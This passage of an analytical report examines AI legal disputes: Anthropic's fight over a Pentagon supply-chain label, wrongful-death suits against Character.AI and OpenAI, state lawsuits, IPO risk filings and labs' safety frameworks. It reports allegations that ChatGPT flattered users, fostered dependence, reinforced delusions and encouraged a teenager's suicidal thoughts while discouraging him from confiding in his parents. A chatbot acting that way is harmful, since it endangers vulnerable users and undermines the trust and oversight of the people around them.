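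Employees did not always side with their companies. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case.

### Appeals and talks

The Pentagon reconsidered its supply-chain risk designation at Anthropic's request and upheld it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Anthropic complained that it should have been told sooner.

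On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November.

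In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are some evidence, but they do not show how many similar requests for full-court review the court refused.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency pause. Both sides then agreed to suspend that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin on free speech or due process, and the D.C. ruling stands, the Supreme Court would have a circuit split to consider.

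Talks have continued alongside the lawsuits. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss Mythos, and Lin noted in August that discussions were still under way. No settlement was publicly known by early December, when Anthropic was preparing to go public.

### The price of keeping a restriction

The Pentagon contract was the smaller part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated the threatened loss at "several billion dollars", which is at least 20 times that yearly figure if "several billion" means $2 billion or more. Most of that loss depended on how other customers might react, so a lab with many business customers that also sell to the government could lose more than its military sales suggest.

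Anthropic has so far suffered much less harm than the government threatened. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, and the government had no legal defence for the order to contractors. A lab that refuses a similar demand could expect to lose its defence business but win some protection for the rest. It would still have to sue, and customers might leave in the weeks before a court acts, which a small lab might not survive.

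The D.C. Circuit's ruling also affects labs that accepted the department's terms. OpenAI's safety layer controls what the military can do with its models, which appears to be the kind of control that Katsas called manipulation. OpenAI's legal position is safer mainly because the department agrees to the layer for now. If a future secretary decided the layer was unreasonable, OpenAI could face the same label, and under the majority's reading its good intentions would not help.

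Labs may also conclude that objecting in private is safer. Lin found that publicity provoked the punishment, and 38 people working in AI told her that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The government denies that publicity mattered. But a lab that cannot tell which account is true has a reason to say less publicly, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn what limits apply to military AI.

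It is hard to generalise further from one case. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits, and the government wanted its model badly enough to keep negotiating. The department also had several other suppliers ready to replace Claude, which made it easier to punish Anthropic. If all the labs had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth's threat would have been much harder to carry out.

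## Chatbot harm lawsuits and the response of OpenAI and Character.AI

Families who blame a chatbot for a relative's death or breakdown have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a smaller company whose app lets people talk to invented characters. In 2026, state governments began suing both companies. No appeals court has settled how liability law applies to model-written text, so neither company could know how much care a jury might require. Character.AI settled its first cases and later went bankrupt. OpenAI is fighting dozens of suits while it adds safeguards.

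### What the courts have not settled

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. Courts have mostly reserved it for physical goods. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a mushroom guide, although two readers had needed liver transplants after relying on the book. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot's answers resemble the contents of a book, but its memory and lack of age checks are closer to the design of a machine.

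If a chatbot is not a product, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that the company took too little care. Negligence alone may be enough for them to win. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to treat the platforms as products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

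The First Amendment could block many of the claims. If a chatbot's words are protected speech, a court can rarely award damages for them. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Plaintiffs answer that a songwriter means to express something, whereas nobody at the chatbot company chose or even saw the words the user received.

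Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It covers information from "another information content provider", and anyone who helps create content, even in part, counts as a provider of it. A model generates its own answers, so on the natural reading the law does not protect the company. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, read it that way. A company can argue that its model only recombines other people's text at a user's request, as a search engine does when it shows an extract.

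Recent rulings on social media do not help OpenAI and Character.AI. A California judge sent claims about the design of several platforms to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Three months later, another judge tentatively let the state's case against TikTok go ahead (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*). Both cases involved other people's posts, where the law protects platforms most strongly.

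Some of these questions affect a company's expected liability more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab faces 100 claims of $5 million each. There is a 15% chance that Section 230 blocks them all. If it does not, there is a 25% chance that the chatbot's text is protected speech, in which case plaintiffs win only 15% of cases, based on design features such as missing age checks. If the text is not protected, plaintiffs win 60% of cases if the chatbot is a product and 40% if it is not, which are equally likely. The lab's expected liability is then about $175 million. The table shows how that figure changes once a court answers one of the questions.

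| Question | Expected liability if yes | Expected liability if no |
|---|---|---|
| Does Section 230 cover the text? | $0 | $206 million |
| Is the text protected speech? | $64 million | $213 million |
| Is the chatbot a product? | $207 million | $143 million |

Whether a chatbot is a product matters least in this example because plaintiffs can still claim negligence. The answer to each legal question would also affect every claim at once, so a company cannot count on its wins and losses to balance out.

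### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot character based on *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders two months earlier. Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Garcia (2025) criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

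In January 2025, Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. It argued that the suit "would impose liability for expressive content" and would violate the right of millions of users to receive speech, as Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in this motion. Google said it had played no part in the boy's death.

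On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. She was "not prepared" to call the model's output speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words that a model strings together are speech. She still allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, as the Free Speech Center notes. She also let the claims against Google proceed, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

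Free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it "misses the mark", because a chatbot communicates with its users in words. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* finds it strange that Judge Conway recognised a right to hear something that she would not yet call speech. The criticism of her reasoning is fair, but Conway left the matter open, and MLex reported that she wanted Character.AI to support its position with evidence.

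No appeals court reviewed Conway's view. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, explains that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not publish the terms. Conway's ruling therefore remains the best-known decision on chatbot liability, though it binds no other judge.

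### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They say that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as unfair competition and wrongful death. It also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm before Adam died, which would make his death a result of the company's choices rather than an accident.

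In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company said that its terms bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar everyone from bypassing its safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times. It also pleaded Section 230. The misuse defence is weaker because OpenAI knew teenagers used ChatGPT, and American courts generally expect manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. It would be stronger if a jury found that Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards.

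OpenAI has used a related defence over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

No judge is publicly known to have ruled on the merits in *Raine*, and the rulings so far concern procedure or temporary protection. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April another San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man whose former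 girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. The order lasted only until a hearing in May, but it shows that a court can restrict a user's access to a chatbot before it decides who is liable.

### Why plaintiffs choose state courts

Plaintiffs tend to win more often in state court than in federal court, as Clermont and Eisenberg found. There are several likely reasons. Jurors come from the plaintiff's own area, and California and many other states accept non-unanimous civil verdicts, while federal juries normally have to agree. State judges can also develop their state's liability law, whereas federal judges have to predict what the state's highest court would do.

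OpenAI cannot easily move the California families' cases to federal court because California is its home state. Suits by states are even harder to move. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a company can move a state's suit to federal court only if the suit raises a question of federal law.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It filed ten counts in state court in rural Highlands County, named Altman personally and demanded a jury. One count alleged that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without the parental consent required by COPPA, a federal privacy law. OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that this count gave federal courts jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Florida called the removal "preposterous". WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort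 Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that the state said it was not suing under COPPA and cited the law only to show a breach of Florida's own consumer statute.

Florida had reason to word its complaint this way. It had sued Meta under COPPA itself in an earlier case, and a federal judge in California ruled that the law generally requires a suit where the defendant is located (Bloomberg Law, *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*). The new wording worked, and by 10 September 2026 Judge Aileen Cannon had sent the OpenAI case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The time in federal court had delayed the case by about ten weeks. On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, and Reuters reported that the state wanted to stop OpenAI from developing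 new models.

OpenAI does not always prefer federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate sued in state court in San Francisco, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court there three weeks later. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the second case so that the state case could go first, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, the Daily Journal (2026) reports.

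These positions make sense if OpenAI mainly wants to face few proceedings, held either near its headquarters or before federal judges. One coordinated case also costs less to defend than many separate ones.

### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Only Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) attributes the separate filings to the states wanting to try the cases before local juries. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia filed outside their state capitals, in Faulkner, Buffalo and Mason counties respectively.

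The main accusation is deception. The states say that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people plan violence. They also say that OpenAI designed it to flatter users and make them dependent. Several states add claims of their own:

- Arizona objects to "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice.
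- Arkansas adds negligence, public nuisance, defective design and breaches of a state privacy law for children and teenagers.
- Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents and has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.
- Montana relies on its privacy law, which restricts features that prolong a minor's use without consent.

A deception claim avoids most of the unsettled legal questions. Section 230 does not apply because the claim concerns OpenAI's own statements about safety, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The states also do not have to show that ChatGPT is a product. Their claims about flattery and addictive design are more vulnerable to the free-speech defence.

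The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $50,000 per violation. If a court counted 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $500 million. Recent cases against Meta make such sums plausible. New Mexico, which had kept its own suit in state court, won a $375 million penalty and another $567 million to repair the harm. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

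OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The call for industry-wide policies is a reasonable objection to rules that would bind only one chatbot, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own chatbot.

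By early December, OpenAI was not publicly known to have tried to move any of the eight cases to federal court. Judge Cannon's ruling makes that harder, and Arkansas and Montana left the company few grounds for doing so by basing their privacy claims on state law. With Florida's suit, nine state courts may now judge much the same conduct. OpenAI could offer a different version of ChatGPT in each state, but it cannot train or test a model separately for a single state such as Iowa, so an order against testing in one state would affect the whole company. California also sued in November, over agent testing rather than harm to chatbot users.

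### Legal events and product changes

Both companies have changed their chatbots repeatedly since the first lawsuit.

| Date | Legal or political event | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces tighter content limits for minors and pop-ups with a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental tools |
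| April 2025 | None against ChatGPT | OpenAI withdraws an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering |
| 4 August 2025 | None against ChatGPT | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI describes planned safeguards, including parental controls |
| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven chatbot companies, and Adam Raine's father and Garcia testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction on the 16th and launches parental controls on the 29th |
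| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning such chatbots for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, and Character.AI and Google settle | OpenAI starts to use age prediction in ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | The San Francisco court coordinates twelve cases | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
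| August 2026 | Florida's suit is pending, and Meta settles with the states | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

The order of events suggests that lawsuits affected when companies announced changes. OpenAI published its post about safeguards on the day the Raines sued, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. But parental controls take more than a day to design, and OpenAI said a week later that work on them was already under way. The suit probably sped up that work, because the controls reached users within five weeks. The withdrawn update and the break reminders came before anyone had sued over a death linked to ChatGPT, so fear of a ruling in such a case can explain them only in part.

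OpenAI announced age prediction three weeks after the Raine suit and before California's governor signed SB 243, which did not require it. The law requires operators to remind users to take breaks and to keep sexual material from them only if the operators know the users are minors, which gives companies some reason not to find out. By estimating ages, OpenAI took on duties that it might otherwise have avoided. It is unclear whether the lawsuits led OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. The families had blamed that model in particular, but OpenAI said it retired the model because few people still used it.

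Character.AI's limit on minors is the costliest change in the table, and no statute in force at the time required it. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It made the change a year after Garcia sued, five months after Conway refused to dismiss her case, and days after California passed its law and senators proposed a national ban. These pressures together very likely caused the change, but the dates cannot show how much each contributed. Meta, which had not faced a comparable wrongful-death suit over its chatbots, also announced parental controls for AI characters that October, after a Reuters investigation into its chatbots' behavior with children. This suggests publicity and regulators can have much the same effect as a lawsuit.

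Liability law can also discourage safety improvements. Courts usually bar plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to add one. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If the San Francisco court treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines could therefore present OpenAI's parental controls to a jury as evidence that a safer design was possible.

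California seemed satisfied at first. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The eight states see the same safeguards as part of a façade, partly because users can easily get around some of them. Neither side has published evidence on how many teenagers the controls have protected.

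### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits against it are one possible cause. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Kentucky's suit against the company was the first by a state over an AI chatbot. Other possible causes are the loss of its founders to Google, its decision to cut off its youngest users and competition from much richer companies.

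A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims usually rank behind secured lenders. A state can continue a case that enforces its consumer laws but cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. In early December a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, the company announced. If ten families had each won $10 million and nobody else had a claim, the sale would have covered about 32% of what they were owed. A penalty the size of New Mexico's against Meta would have been more than eleven times the sale price.

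In the economic model, a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes takes too little care. Character.AI fit this model in its first years, when it let teenagers use its characters with few safeguards. It fit less well in late 2025, when it adopted a stricter limit on minors than OpenAI did. By then, the company's assets may have mattered less than the risk that a court order or a new law could close the app. Its founders and Google were also defendants, and they had far more to lose in damages.

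State officials still had influence after Character.AI went bankrupt. Forty-two attorneys general objected in November to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company later said that under-18s' accounts and data would not go to the buyer, although other users' data would. A family with a new claim over the old app may recover little from the bankrupt company, so Google, which has much larger assets, is the more attractive defendant.

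## Whether unsettled law raises or lowers spending on safety

Outsiders cannot tell whether unsettled law has raised or lowered the frontier labs' spending on safety, because few labs publish a safety budget and the available figures measure other things. Stock market filings, revised safety frameworks, lawsuits and insurance policies are better evidence of the labs' incentives than of their spending.

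### What outsiders can measure

Companies and former employees have released a few numbers, and each covers a different activity.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years | A promise to one team, which never received that much, *Fortune* reported; OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Meta, January 2024 | About $5 billion in the previous year and 40,000 people | Safety and security across the company, including moderation of its social networks |
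| Google DeepMind, August 2024 | Growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024 | Staff on its teams for the safety of very advanced AI, without a total |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, August 2024 | A fall from about 30 people to about 16 | OpenAI staff working on long-term safety, by his own estimate |
| OpenAI's foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, with no deadline | Planned spending on health and on making society resilient to AI |

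Meta's figure is the largest annual one, but it reveals almost nothing about how Meta tests its AI models for severe risks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. The experts base their grades mostly on published documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
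|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five improved in the year the EU published its code of practice and California enacted SB 53. But the institute changed its criteria between editions, and a lab can earn a better grade by publishing a policy it already followed.

Even an accurate spending figure could mislead, because the companies are growing so fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose hypothetically that its quarterly safety budget rose from $30 million to $200 million over that year. That would look like a strong response to legal pressure, but safety spending would have fallen from about 2% of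 revenue to about 1%.

### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes its finances and the main risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October. According to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the filing's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

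Anthropic warned investors about several of the disputes in which it is involved:

- Copyright: it wrote that courts in the United States and elsewhere have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training AI models, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026) reports. It also professed a good-faith belief that its practices are lawful. That sentence does legal work, since such a belief, if reasonable, protects a company from the highest copyright damages.
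- The federal government: it listed the Pentagon's supply-chain label, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, export controls that could return and the White House's framework for models before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. It also warned that officials might enforce rules against it that they do not enforce against its rivals.
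- Its own advocacy: it told investors that the rules it supports could slow its growth, in passages that Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes at length.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed for its own share sale in May 2026. It named the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as particular risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images, as Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026) had reported from a draft of the filing.

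SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, describes how a government can punish one company for another's conduct. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not then own. Unlike an independent lab, a group like Musk's therefore has to consider how an AI dispute might affect its rockets and satellites.

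### How much a risk warning proves

These warnings are weak evidence of what the companies do. American securities law lets investors sue over a material omission from such a filing without proving intent to deceive. An extra warning does a company almost no harm, so its lawyers include nearly everything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, but the warning does not show that Anthropic does less testing for that reason.

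The warnings are better evidence of what lawyers consider material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. SpaceX's lawyers listed SB 53 even though its maximum penalty is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and SpaceX is a much larger company than xAI alone. They may have been thinking of publicity and stricter future laws, or just being thorough.

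The tense of a company's risk warning is also informative. The federal appeals court for California held in cases against Alphabet (2021) and Facebook (2023) that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred, so lawyers choose carefully between "may" and "have". Anthropic wrote that regulators "have" used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny and could continue to do so. It was therefore admitting that this had already happened, which bears directly on whether companies benefit from being open about safety.

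Money a company sets aside for lawsuits is stronger evidence of the losses it expects than a warning is, because US accounting rules require it to record a loss that is probable and can be estimated. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December 2025, partly for complaints about Grok's sexualised images. This is 530 times SB 53's maximum penalty, which suggests that the company's accountants expected much larger losses from injury claims than from safety statutes. The sum does not show how much SpaceX spent on preventing such images.

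Filings can also omit things. SOC Investment Group raised the question of testing xAI's assets for a loss of value in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, says he thinks Anthropic's filing understates its willingness to pay for safety. He reads the filing as an attempt to claim a large mission while sounding like a normal company. If he is right, a lab would rather play down its safety spending to investors, whereas it might exaggerate that spending to regulators.

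Corporate law gives Anthropic some protection if it spends more on safety. It is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. A shareholder would have trouble suing over a decision to delay a model for testing. Anthropic also has $131 billion in cash by Mowshowitz's count, about 87 times the copyright settlement. Computing power is scarcer. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on capacity rented at short notice, and a chip running a safety test cannot serve customers.

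### Why the labs changed their safety frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

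The stated reason in both cases is competition. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, a lab that withholds it loses customers and prevents little harm. Critics can answer that each lab may cite another's release to justify its own, so a single careless release could loosen standards at every lab. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger only to the extent that outsiders can check them.

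The clause also lets OpenAI use the exception without violating its framework, which matters legally because California has required large labs to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the clause.

Anthropic loosened its safety policy in stages. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules to exclude some insider threats. In late February 2026 it replaced the whole policy. The 2023 version had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In the new version, Anthropic promised to delay only if it was ahead in the AI race and its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The new policy also added regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

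Anthropic explained that a pause by one company would do little if others continued, that the strictest safeguards were very hard to achieve alone, and that governments had been slow to act. The last reason concerns missing law rather than unsettled law. In the economic model, too, competition made care more expensive and so reduced it. A rule that bound every lab would remove that pressure, and Anthropic says it wants one.

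The new policy was probably not connected to the Pentagon's ultimatum, though some commentators have linked them because they came in the same week. The Pentagon was demanding changes to the limits on military use of Claude, which Anthropic refused, but it had not asked for changes to the rules on training. A policy of that length also takes months to write.

A hidden legal motive is more plausible. A company that breaks a public promise can face claims of deception, which are a greater risk when it is about to sell shares, so Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to dislike an absolute promise to pause. But Anthropic had already put its obligations under SB 53 into a separate document, so that law gave it little reason to weaken its voluntary commitments.

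Legal and competitive pressures seem to have moved the documents in different directions. When labs cited a statute, they mostly described their practices in more detail, as Anthropic and xAI did in December 2025 and OpenAI did for the EU's code in July 2026. They reserved the right to do less when they cited rivals. None of these revisions cited a question that courts had left open.

Securities law may have prompted one disclosure. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for research dramatically accelerated by AI, according to Rijo. Eight days later, in another amendment, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic might have announced this anyway, but a company selling shares has a well-settled duty to correct its prospectus when the facts change.

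### When safety research becomes evidence

When a court decides whether a company was careless, it considers what the company knew. If the company's own tests revealed a danger and it sold the product unchanged, a plaintiff can use its files to prove that the company knew, and a jury may add punitive damages. In a 1981 California case over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a collision, Ford's own crash tests helped justify $3.5 million in punitive damages.

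In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit findings about harm to teenagers on its social media platforms. The case shows a company reducing its written record because it feared litigation, and such an attempt can become worse evidence than the research would have been.

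The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death shows how monitoring can help both sides. In their complaint, his parents say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and they argue that the company therefore knew he was in danger. OpenAI uses records of the same conversations to argue that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Without monitoring, the family would have had less evidence to quote, but OpenAI would have had no evidence that its safeguards were operating.

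Publishing creates a similar risk. Anthropic complained to investors that its disclosures bring it stricter treatment than less transparent competitors receive. SpaceX warned that its public privacy statements could lead to enforcement if it does not follow them.

A small example shows when a lab would rather not know. Suppose that customers want a safety test and that running it is worth $4 million to the lab after costs. There is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cause $100 million in damages, or $300 million if the lab knew of the flaw and left it in place. The lab can repair a flaw only after finding it. Without the extra damages for knowledge, the lab would always run the test. With them, it runs the test only if a repair would be cheap enough:

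| Legal situation | The lab tests if a repair would cost less than |
|---|---|
| A court is certain to hold it liable for the flaw | $120 million |
| There is an even chance of liability | $70 million |
| There is an even chance, and failure to test raises damages by half | $95 million |

Uncertainty about liability lowers the highest repair cost at which a lab will still do safety research, because the lab expects to pay less if it stays ignorant of a problem. Treating a failure to test as a fault reverses about half of that drop. So the risk that labs will avoid research because of the evidence it could produce is greatest when the repair is expensive, such as holding back a flagship model, and small when a filter would fix the problem.

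Legislators can change this calculation. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, including attempts to make its system misbehave. If the company finds the violation through an internal review, it has the defence only if it also substantially follows a recognised risk-management standard. American aviation regulators have long given pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. A company can also run sensitive tests through its lawyers, but confidentiality protects what it told them, not the underlying facts. Confidentiality may also keep the results from the engineers who need them.

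### What insurers cover and ask for

Insurers could push labs towards documented testing, since they want evidence before they set a price. This is beginning to happen for narrow products. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failure of AI tools, and it assesses how well a tool performs before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and links its insurance to the result. In both cases, a written test lowers the price of cover or makes it possible.

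Insurance is harder for frontier labs to get. In late 2025 several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, and an industry body prepared standard exclusions for generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

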